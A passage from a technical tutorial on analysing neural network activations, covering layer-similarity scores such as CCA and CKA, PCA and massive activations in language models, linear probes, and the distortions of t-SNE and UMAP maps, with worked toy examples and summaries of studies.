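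| Whisper | Transcribe and translate speech | A middle layer | Last layers of the encoder, the part that processes the audio |

The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 become more like its early features again because the network is trained to identify those features. These layers also lose much of the information about phonemes and words, so analyzing only the last layer would underestimate what the network has learned.

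The phoneme and word results would exceed a chance baseline. CCA chooses weights that maximise the correlation, so it always finds some correlation by chance. If a researcher chose the weights and calculated the score on the same 7,000 segments, a layer of 768 neurons and a set of unrelated labels would have a mean squared correlation of about 768/7,000, or 0.11, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. Pasad instead chose the weights on 80% of the data, tuned the settings on another 10% and calculated the score on the remaining 10%, where unrelated labels should score close to zero. Networks with random weights did not reproduce the patterns either, so the patterns come from training.

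The results for parts of speech and meaning are harder to interpret. The reference for "light" is 52% noun and 41% adjective, with small shares for other classes, whatever sentence the word appears in. A layer that recognised words but ignored the sentence could therefore correlate with the reference. Pasad also left the untrained networks out of these comparisons.

A model's activations can have a high CCA score with a property that ordinary distances between them don't reflect well. The base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a model similar to HuBERT, had similar correlations with word identity. But when Pasad used the cosine distance between averaged activation vectors to decide whether two recordings contained the same word, WavLM did much better. The gap shrank when the comparison aligned the recordings frame by frame, so averaging had lost some of the word information in wav2vec 2.0's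 activations.

Pasad also tried other scores, including CKA, which never exceeded 0.4 for phonemes and words, or 0.2 for meaning. These low values don't mean that the information is missing. In the toy layer, neuron 2 exactly follows a reference that separates "e" and "p" from "a" and "t". CCA is 1, but CKA is only 0.03 because neuron 2 accounts for so little of the layer's variance. Phoneme labels also limit CKA because their variance is spread evenly over many directions. With 39 equally common phonemes, a layer with an effective dimension of 6 cannot have a CKA above √(6/38), or 0.40, however well it separates them.

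### Testing the speech results against performance

To test whether the scores help to predict which layers work well for a task, Pasad trained small models on the activations of one layer at a time, for tasks such as transcription and recognising what a speaker wants. Across ten combinations of task and network, the ranking of layers by their correlation with word identity closely matched their ranking by performance (mean rank correlation 0.90). A common alternative is to train a model on all layers at once and see which ones it weights most heavily. Those weights had a mean rank correlation of only 0.66 with performance.

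Models trained to transcribe speech from layers 22 and 24 of a large wav2vec 2.0 network failed to learn the task, even though those layers had a CCA score of about 0.6. A layer can contain information that a particular model has difficulty learning to use.

Pasad ran a stricter test by using the analysis to change the network. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 contain little information about phonemes and words, and they change most during fine-tuning, the further training that teaches the network to transcribe speech. Pasad therefore gave some of these layers new random weights before fine-tuning. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the last three layers cut the share of wrong words from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, resetting only the last layer cut it from 11.3% to 10.9%. The layers picked out by the analysis were indeed a poor starting point for transcription, though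 this mattered much less with more training data.

The same approach worked less well for deciding where to add small trainable modules to HuBERT. When every layer had a module, the activations up to layer 9 hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggested that only the modules in the last three layers mattered. But for classifying remarks in a conversation, the best four positions were layers 1, 7, 11 and 12, although the comparison had given no reason to choose layer 1. These four modules scored 75.7, about the same as the 75.5 for modules in all 12 layers.

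### Language models at similar depths

When neither layer in a comparison has a known meaning, a pattern across many pairs of layers can be more informative than any single score. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for such a pattern in 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran the same 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation vector at every layer. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another by measuring how much each text's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two layers.

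The result for two models is a matrix with one row for each layer of the first and one column for each layer of the second. An invented example with three layers per model shows how to read it:

| | B: early | B: middle | B: late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: early | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A: middle | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A: late | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The highest values run along the diagonal, so each layer of model A is most similar to the layer at the same relative depth in model B. If depth made no difference, all the values would be about the same. A square block of high values would mean several neighbouring layers arrange the texts in almost the same way.

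Wolfram and Schein found that, for every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths were more similar to each other. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

This finding would hold after correcting for chance. With 2,048 texts, two unrelated layers of any width would share an average of only 0.05 neighbours out of ten per text, so differences in width cannot produce the diagonal.

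The statistical test is less strict about what counts as "near the diagonal". If two models have different numbers of layers, the diagonal becomes a band, which gets wider as the difference grows. The band covers 26% of the matrix for Gemma (42 layers) and Llama (32 layers), and 61% for Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). A higher average inside such a wide band shows that the early layers of one model differ from the late layers of the other, but not that each layer has a close counterpart. In the matrix for the second pair, the early layers match almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller one.

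Neighbouring cells are also not independent, because adjacent layers have similar activations. Wolfram and Schein therefore compared each matrix with random matrices assembled from its own 5-by-5 blocks, which keeps neighbouring cells together but breaks up the diagonal. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005.

The pattern also appeared for film reviews, but some other kinds of text produced different patterns. When one model processed English books and the other processed their German translations, only a weak diagonal remained. Gemma-2-9B and a version of it trained to follow instructions were similar at all depths on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts containing instructions. A similarity score therefore describes two models on a particular set of inputs and may not hold for others.

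Wolfram and Schein do not claim that neighbour overlap is the correct measure of similarity, or that they know why the layers have these neighbours. Many of the neighbours in the first Llama–Gemma match ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Since the vectors came from the last token, the match may partly reflect how the texts ended. Wolfram and Schein found no such obvious feature in the match between the later layers.

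### Removing similar layers from time-series models

If several layers in a row have nearly the same activations, some of them may be unnecessary. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, using networks that forecast time series and fill gaps in them. They drew CKA matrices comparing the layers within each network and picked out blocks of similar layers by eye. They kept the first and last layer of each block and skipped the rest, which removed 14 of the 24 layers in MOMENT-Large.

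| Task for MOMENT-Large | All layers | 14 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting power-grid data after fine-tuning (squared error) | 0.385 | 0.388 |
| Filling gaps in the same data without fine-tuning (squared error) | 0.371 | 0.673 |
| Filling gaps in electricity-use data without fine-tuning (squared error) | 0.250 | 0.819 |
| Classifying time series, average of 91 data sets (accuracy) | 79.4% | 78.1% |

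After fine-tuning, the smaller network forecast about as well as the original. But fine-tuning lets the remaining layers adapt, so the missing layers may still have been useful before they were removed. Without fine-tuning, the error in filling gaps rose on all nine data sets, by 39% to 228%. Anomaly detection also got worse. The original network did better on 28 data sets and the smaller one on 7. Chronos-Large, another forecasting model, was less affected without fine-tuning, but its errors still rose on 22 of 27 data sets when it lost the inner layers of all its blocks.

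The effect of skipping layers also depended on the block. Skipping layers 20 to 22 of MOMENT-Large lowered the error on three of the nine data sets, while skipping layers 2 to 4 lowered it on only one. Removing the same number of layers from outside the blocks would show whether CKA had identified the most expendable ones. Skipping layers reduced the model's estimated size by 53% but its running time by only 5%.

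Wiliński and colleagues found similar patterns with cosine similarity and SVCCA, so the blocks are probably not an artifact of CKA or due to chance. The conclusion that similar layers are redundant is weaker, because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activations it receives, which makes adjacent layers similar even when the addition matters. Suppose neuron 2 of the toy layer had an activation of 1 for every sound, and one layer then added 1 for "e" and "p". The CKA between the activations before and after this layer would be 0.9995, but without the layer the network could not tell "a" from "e".

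Evidence from language models is also mixed. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which layers to remove. One picked layers with high CKA, and the other picked layers whose computations depended little on each other. In the Pythia family, the two methods damaged the models to a similar degree in 10 of 15 cases. The paper concludes that neither method guarantees a layer is safe to remove.

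### Tables, heartbeats, brain recordings and proteins

*Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) found signs that the middle layers of TabPFN v2, a network that makes predictions from tables, share a representation. Linear probes trained on one layer still worked on later layers. But swapping middle layers made the predictions much worse, so the layers probably perform different operations on similar activations.

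In models for tables, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that later layers could often make up for a skipped middle or late layer, but not for a skipped first layer. The choice of similarity score also affects how alike layers appear. In TabICL, another such model, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that CKA stayed high between distant layers while the cosine similarity of their activation vectors fell. Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, so it can miss a change of direction that would matter to a later layer.

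A similar pattern in heart recordings needs checking. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) used CKA on 2,500 recordings and found that ten successive blocks of the ECG-JEPA model were nearly identical. The comparison used an RBF kernel of width 1.0. If that width is absolute, rather than a multiple of the typical distance between inputs, it could be far too small. Each recording would then count as similar only to itself, and any two layers would score close to 1. Repeating the comparison with shuffled recordings would reveal this.

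*Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models* (Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, 2026) directly compares similarity with performance. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and laboratories use different numbers of them. The researchers removed electrodes from the input of four models and measured how much the activation vectors changed. They also trained linear probes to tell whether a person's eyes were open or which hand the person imagined moving. They trained these probes on data from all the electrodes and tested them on data from fewer electrodes.

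The two results often disagreed. With the fewest electrodes, the cosine similarity to the original vectors fell to about 0.5 for the model CBraMod and about 0.75 for the others. Yet CBraMod's probes lost little performance, while LUNA's lost more even though its vectors had changed less. For a third model, REVE, the loss depended on how the researchers pooled its outputs. Averaging them by brain region worked much better than using the model's learned summary, although both came from the same encoder.

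Steglich and colleagues also used CKA to check whether differences between people stayed the same, and found that they largely did. The CKA result needs a chance baseline, because one of the two data sets had only 100 people, few enough for unrelated representations to have a high CKA. This problem doesn't affect the disagreement between cosine similarity and probe performance.

Protein researchers can use laboratory measurements as a reference. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) predicted each protein's measured properties from those of its nearest neighbours in each layer. Fine-tuning improved groupings that were already partly present. In ESM2 models, the first layers contributed less than later ones, while in ESMC models they contributed about as much as all but the last. Related proteins often have similar properties, so repeating the prediction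 with neighbours found by comparing raw sequences would show how much the network adds.

### Information in a layer and its effect on the output

Comparing activations with known properties shows which layers contain information about those properties, and comparing layers with each other shows where that information changes. Neither comparison shows that the model's output depends on the information. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) therefore uses separate tests for whether a property is present in a model's activations and whether it plays a causal role.

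*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) examined language models with half their layers removed. The remaining layers still had a high CKA with the deep layers of the original models, but the models' accuracy on science questions had fallen to chance level.

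## Linear projection with principal component analysis

A similarity score sums up whole layers in one number, so it can't show where individual inputs lie. To see that, researchers plot the activation vectors as points. Reducing a vector from, say, 768 dimensions to the two of a picture usually loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Statisticians developed it in the early twentieth century. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report that the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they found dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

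### The algorithm

PCA starts from an activation matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron:

1. Subtract each neuron's mean over the inputs. The result is the centred matrix X.
2. Find the direction v₁, a list of one weight per neuron with length 1, along which the inputs vary most. This is the direction that maximises λ₁ = ‖Xv₁‖².
3. Among all directions at right angles to v₁, find the one that maximises λ₂ = ‖Xv₂‖², and continue in the same way.
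4. Multiply X by the first two directions. Each input's values in Xv₁ and Xv₂, its first and second principal components, are its coordinates in the picture.
5. Report the share of variance that each component explains, λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

The singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ gives all the directions at once as the columns of V, and the squared diagonal entries of Σ are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The components are uncorrelated with each other, and *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) includes this property in its definition. According to de Bodt and colleagues, no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance or allows a more accurate reconstruction of the data.

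In the toy layer, the first direction is neuron 1 minus neuron 3, divided by √2 to give it length 1. The second is neuron 2 alone.

| Sound | Centred activations | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, −0.5, −2) | 2.83 | −0.5 |
| e | (2, 0.5, −2) | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| t | (−2, −0.5, 2) | −2.83 | −0.5 |
| p | (−2, 0.5, 2) | −2.83 | 0.5 |

The squared scores on the first component add up to 32, and those on the second add up to 1. The first component, which separates the vowels from the plosives, therefore explains 32/33 of the variance, or 97%. The second explains the other 3%. A third component would explain none, because the layer has only two independent directions.

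Keeping only the first component and converting it back into activations gives (4, 1.5, 0) for both "a" and "e". The squared errors for the four sounds add up to 1, which is the λ of the discarded component. The reconstruction is 97% accurate by this measure, but the later neuron that distinguishes "a" from "e" would no longer respond to either.

The sign of each direction in a PCA plot is arbitrary, so two programs may draw mirror images of each other. If two components explain the same share of the variance, any rotation of the pair is equally good, as *Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper, points out. If the shares are close but not equal, a small change in the data can rotate the plot.

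### Choices that change the picture

The result depends on how the researcher prepares the activations, even in a layer with three neurons:

| Preparation of the toy layer | First component | Share | Second component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | Vowels against plosives | 97% | Neuron 2 | 3% |
| Not centred | Mostly overall activity | 56% | Vowels against plosives | 43% |
| Centred, neuron 2 times ten | Neuron 2 | 76% | Vowels against plosives | 24% |
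| Centred, every neuron scaled to variance 1 | Vowels against plosives | 67% | Neuron 2 | 33% |
| Centred, vowels only | Neuron 2 | 100% | None | – |

Without centring, PCA measures from zero instead of from the average activation vector, and the first direction leans towards that average. In the toy layer, "a" and "t" then have the same first component, 2.96, and "e" and "p" both have 3.44. The shares in this row are of the summed squares, not the variance. Some researchers skip centring on purpose because centring moves the origin and so changes the angles between vectors.

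PCA gives more weight to neurons with large activations, so scaling affects the result. Scaling every neuron to the same variance removes this effect but amplifies noise, the same trade-off as between CKA and CCA. Researchers can also scale each input's activation vector to length 1, which removes differences in overall strength between inputs but keeps the relative sizes of the activations within each vector.

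The choice of inputs affects the components as much as the scaling does. If the data contain only vowels, the difference between "a" and "e" accounts for all of the variance instead of 3%. A very common kind of input can also dominate the first components because it supplies most of the rows.

Many plotting programs stretch each axis to fill the frame, which can distort distances. Here, it would make "a" look as far from "e" as from "t". De Bodt and colleagues recommend using the same scale on both axes and labeling each axis with its component's share of the variance.

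### Very large activations in language models

In language models, a few neurons with unusually large activations can dominate the first components of PCA, just as they can dominate cosine similarity. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cites a common definition, under which a layer has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls them pervasive. They usually appear at a few tokens, especially the first, and make those tokens' vectors extremely long.

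Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single very long token vector is enough to dominate PCA without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every token onto the first token's direction captures all of M, and the first principal component must capture at least as much. Its share of the total squared length is therefore at least M / (M + R). Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first vector has length 100 while the others have length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 999, so the share is at least 90.9%. Centring barely changes this, because subtracting the mean removes only about a thousandth of the long vector.

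Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found first-token vectors that grew by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. When they removed the calculation that creates the long vector in LLaMA3 8B, the variance stayed spread over many more directions.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect with centred activations from the middle layers of ten models. The first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. For some models, they repeated the PCA without the first token and without the special tokens that mark, for example, the start of a text:

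| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Leaving out the first token stops the first component from dominating the variance in GPT-2 and Llama, but not in Pythia or Qwen. It also fails in Llama if the text begins without the usual start marker, and the component's share of the variance then falls only from 98% to 91%. The share varies by layer too. In Pythia-160M, it was 5% in the input vectors, 93% in layer 4 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it was about 4% or 5% at all of these points, so the concentration comes from training.

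Other measurements are lower. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the neuron with the most variance accounted for 9% of the total on average and 17% at most. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, while hundreds were needed in models without them. It lists Llama-3-8B in the second group, although Delisle and Tan found a dominant component in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's large values occur mostly at the start token, so the difference may depend on whether a study records that token.

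A component with 97% of the variance can contain little about the text. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan could predict a token's position much better from the rest of the activation vector (R² of 0.83) than from the first component (0.17). GPT-2's predictions still depend on that component, since replacing it with its overall average raised the prediction error from 3.93 to 4.73. But replacing it with the average for the same token position left the error at 3.93, so the component hardly distinguishes one text from another. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same position-average replacement raised the error from 2.58 to 4.44, so there the component does vary between texts.

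A researcher who makes a PCA plot of a language model's activations therefore needs to check which tokens and neurons produce the first component. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the long vectors point in nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers, which makes this direction easy to recognise. If it dominates, the researcher can remove it or scale all vectors to length 1 before running PCA.

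### Attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMa

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, used several of these precautions. In each block of GPT-2 and LLaMa, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Ning and colleagues recorded the output of each component before the model added it to that component's input. Their text came from books published before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa.

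They left the first token out of most plots because its long vector would hide everything else. They did not centre the activations, to keep the position of the origin. To save memory, they first used PCA to reduce LLaMa's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512. For the plots of whole layers, they scaled the vectors to length 1 because later layers have longer vectors, which would otherwise dominate.

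In the middle blocks of both models, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied separate regions of the PCA plot. They remained separate when the vectors were scaled to length 1, so the separation is not due only to one type of output being larger. Ning and colleagues had not found this pattern in earlier work.

Each point in these plots is an average over all passages at one position in one layer. Averaging removes the differences between passages, so groups that overlap for single tokens can look separated. It also keeps anything that a part adds to every token regardless of the text. The two regions could therefore reflect constant offsets, not different ways of processing language. Subtracting each part's average output in each layer before the projection would test this.

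Ning and colleagues plotted single tokens with UMAP, a neighbour-based method described in the next section, and the two groups were also separate in those plots. Because UMAP includes random steps, they repeated it several times. The separation appeared in every run, although in some LLaMa plots a few distant points squeezed all the others into a small area. These repeated runs test whether the separation depends on UMAP's random steps. Exact PCA always gives the same result for the same data, so checking a PCA result requires repeating the analysis with different texts.

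### Pictures compared with linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to detect a specific property from a layer's activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, and assigns one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on inputs with known labels. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels, so those directions may not separate inputs with different labels.

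The later neuron in the toy network already works as such a probe before its ReLU. Its sum is positive for "e" and "p" and negative for "a" and "t", so it always separates the first pair from the second, along a direction that accounts for 3% of the variance.

As with CCA, only a probe's score on held-out inputs is meaningful, because a probe with enough neurons can fit even random labels.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compares pictures with probes. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their weights compressed to run on a small graphics card. Each model processed true and false answers from four data sets of 400 items each. Three contain questions or claims in ordinary language, and the fourth contains simple generated statements, such as one naming a country's capital. Aiersilan recorded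 the vector of the answer's last token in every layer and trained a probe on 70% of the items to tell true answers from false ones.

On held-out items, the best probe for each model and data set ranked a random true answer above a random false one with a probability of 0.904 to 1.000. Choosing the best of 29 or 33 layers on about 80 test items raises these figures somewhat, but hardly enough to explain them.

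Aiersilan used a separation ratio, rather than a probe, to choose layers for a set of PCA and t-SNE plots. The ratio is the distance between the centres of the true and false answers divided by the average spread within each group. The table compares the layer with the highest ratio to the layer where the linear probe did best. Layer 0 is the token's input vector, before the first block.

| Data set | Llama: ratio / probe | Mistral: ratio / probe | Qwen: ratio / probe |
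|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 14 / 13 | 0 / 16 | 19 / 19 |
| HaluEval-QA | 32 / 15 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 19 |
| FEVER | 0 / 17 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 20 |
| Generated statements | 12 / 32 | 14 / 18 | 18 / 17 |

In six of the twelve cases the ratio was highest in layer 0, where the vector depends only on which token the answer ends with. Any difference between true and false answers there comes from their wording. The plots of these layers show heavily overlapping clouds, so the ratio was a poor guide even to visible separation. Aiersilan's main text describes the ratio as rising and levelling off along with the probe's performance in all models and data sets, but these six cases contradict that. (For the generated statements, the probes were nearly perfect in many layers, so their best layer is somewhat arbitrary.)

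The two methods agreed in Llama and Qwen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common errors. Aiersilan reports that the true and false answers are clearly separated in PCA plots of layers 14 and 19. The difference between true and false answers must therefore account for a noticeable part of the variance in those layers. The linear probes still mislabelled almost a fifth of the test answers, so the groups probably overlap more than Aiersilan's description suggests.

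A researcher who had used only the ratio and the plots would have missed the signal in half the cases. The results of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues are consistent with this. Their linear probes for question answering and sentiment worked best between 25% and 75% of the way through the models, where a single direction held most of the variance. They suggest that this compression makes the information easier to read. A simpler possibility is that the dominant direction belongs to the first token and has little to do with the arrangement of the vectors the probes use.

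### What the projection keeps and loses

A PCA plot never makes two inputs look farther apart than they are. The squared distance between two activation vectors is the sum of their squared differences on all components, and the plot leaves out some of these terms. Points far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the layer, but points that overlap may be far apart on an omitted component.

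If a line in a PCA plot separates two groups, a linear probe with the corresponding weights would separate the same inputs in the full layer. Since PCA does not use the labels, this separation is less likely to come from overfitting than one that a probe finds in its own training data. Groups that a probe can separate in the full layer may still overlap in the plot, as they do along the toy layer's first component.

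A researcher can add new inputs to the map by subtracting the old means and multiplying by the old directions, which leaves the existing points unchanged. The louder recording of "a" from the first section, with activations (8, 2, 0), is placed at (5.66, 0.5). However, the stated loss covers only the inputs used to find the directions. Projecting onto two components loses nothing for the original four sounds, but it loses 20% of the new recording's squared distance from the mean, because that recording's activations in neurons 1 and 3 don't add up to 4.

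The first two components often explain little of the variance in real data. De Bodt and colleagues projected 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, and the first two components explained only 6.6% of the variance. The plot showed no clear groups, although other methods revealed clear topics in the same vectors. In human genetic data, one group of people overlapped with others on the first two components but separated from them on the third. Plotting further pairs of components can reveal such separations. Some researchers also report how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 95% in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026).

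Adding more components does not help if the components mix several properties. PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, but the directions that correspond to meaningful properties may overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this as a weakness of PCA. Another weakness it lists is that much of the interesting information depends on context and does not show up as overall variance. The review cites tests in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's output.

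Curved patterns are also hard to recognise in a single plot. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position in the text, and these vectors form a kind of helix in many dimensions. When Ning and colleagues averaged the activations at each position and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components, every pair showed a clear pattern, but no single plot showed the whole shape. A linear projection can change the viewing angle but can't unroll the curve, so positions on different turns of a helix can overlap in a flat plot, just as a coiled spring looks like a ring from one end.

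## Neighbour-based maps: t-SNE and UMAP

Unlike PCA, which shows the data from a single angle, neighbour embeddings place every input as a point in the plane and move the points until inputs that were close together in the layer are close together on the map. The two most popular are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), from 2008, and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), from 2018. Both often show distinct clusters where PCA shows overlapping points, and researchers disagree about how well those clusters reflect structure in the activations.

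### How t-SNE makes a map

t-SNE turns distances into affinities, which are large for close neighbours and small for distant inputs. It computes one set of affinities from the activation vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, and another from the map points y₁, y₂ and so on. It then moves the points until the two sets agree as well as possible:

1. For each input i, compute its affinity for every other input j from a bell curve centred on xᵢ, scaled so that the affinities add up to 1: p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).
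2. Adjust the width σᵢ of each curve until its perplexity reaches a value that the researcher has chosen. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the affinities. An input that divided its affinity equally among 30 others would have a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count.
3. Combine the two directions: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of inputs.
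4. Compute the affinities on the map with a different curve: qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.
5. Move the points by gradient descent to reduce the relative entropy, KL = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

The relative entropy penalises a map heavily for placing close neighbours far apart, and much less for placing distant inputs side by side. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, an input can have many more neighbours at similar distances than will fit around a point in the plane. The curve in step 4 eases this crowding because it has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. This lets moderately distant inputs move further out.

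For the toy layer and a perplexity of 2, σ is about 2.87 for every sound. The sound "a" has an affinity of 0.77 to "e", 0.12 to "t" and 0.11 to "p". With only four points, the map can match these affinities exactly. The sounds form a rectangle in the map, with a distance of 0.84 between the sounds of a pair and 3.21 between the pairs. In the layer, those distances are 1 and 5.66, so even a perfect t-SNE map changes the proportions.

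### Attraction and repulsion

The gradient of the relative entropy shows how the points move:

∂KL/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Gradient descent moves a point against this gradient. The term with pᵢⱼ pulls two points together if their inputs are neighbours in the layer, and the term with qᵢⱼ pushes all points apart. The map stops changing when these forces balance. Many different maps usually meet this condition, so the result can depend on the starting positions.

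UMAP also uses attraction and repulsion. It links each input to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then lays the graph out in the plane. The researcher sets the number of neighbours, which is similar to perplexity in t-SNE, and a minimum distance that controls how tightly neighbouring points can pack. De Bodt and colleagues identify UMAP's stronger attraction as its main difference from t-SNE, and report that other differences, such as the choice of weights, matter little. Stronger attraction makes the clusters more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs that PCA had shown as a blur, UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries. Whether a reader notices broad or narrow groups therefore depends partly on how the method balances attraction and repulsion.

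### The same map from very different distances

t-SNE ignores any constant that is added to all squared distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build most of their results on this property. To see why it holds, add a constant C to every squared distance in step 1. Each exponential splits into two factors:

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−C / 2σᵢ²)

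The second factor is the same for every j, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The affinities stay the same, and the same σᵢ still gives the chosen perplexity. Steps 3 to 5 never use the original distances, so the map does not change. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the map unchanged, because σᵢ scales in proportion.

Suppose the toy layer gains four neurons, each of which responds to just one sound, with an activation of √500 (about 22.4). Any two sounds now differ in two of the new neurons, which adds 500 + 500 = 1,000 to their squared distance.

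| | Original layer | 1,000 added to squared distances | t-SNE map of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance a–e | 1.00 | 31.64 | 0.84 |
| Distance a–t | 5.66 | 32.12 | 3.21 |
| Distance a–p | 5.74 | 32.14 | 3.31 |
| Silhouette score, vowels against plosives | 0.825 | 0.015 | 0.74 |

In the enlarged layer the four sounds are almost equally far apart, yet the map shows two clearly separate pairs.

Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any inputs divided into clusters and any factor between 0 and 1, there is an impostor data set whose silhouette score is smaller by that factor but whose possible t-SNE maps are identical to those of the original at every perplexity. They also built an impostor from real data on 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The maps of the real and impostor data were almost indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor were far weaker.

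The constant does have some effect on UMAP. UMAP's map of the impostor cells placed the clusters in different positions but otherwise looked much the same. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many researchers do, also breaks the exact equality. Even so, in tests with artificial data, similar maps still came from data with very different silhouette scores.

Adding a constant to every distance, as the impostors do, doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. Hierarchical clustering of the impostor cells also gave a tree with the same general structure as the original. A t-SNE map can therefore still be right about which inputs belong together without showing how far apart the groups are.

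### Small changes and single points

Nearly equal distances also make the map unstable. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce from n points can come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. This is again because adding a large enough constant to the squared distances of any data set, then rescaling, makes them all nearly equal without changing the map. In their test on 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by about 1% produced strikingly different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

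These changes were chosen to disrupt the map, and random noise would rarely produce a particular map. But distances between activation vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries tend to be similar, so a map of them can depend on small differences between those distances.

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups cleanly. When they added a single point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the squared distance between two random points is about twice their squared distance to the mean, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most others and received much of their affinity. A lower perplexity makes this worse. The PCA projection barely changed. UMAP was less affected by a single point, but several such points also distorted its clusters.

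A researcher could reproduce this attack by accident, for example by plotting the average activation vector alongside the individual inputs as a reference. The effect took more added points on text. Bergam and colleagues mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 specially constructed points roughly halved the articles' silhouette score on the t-SNE map.

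### Outliers that vanish

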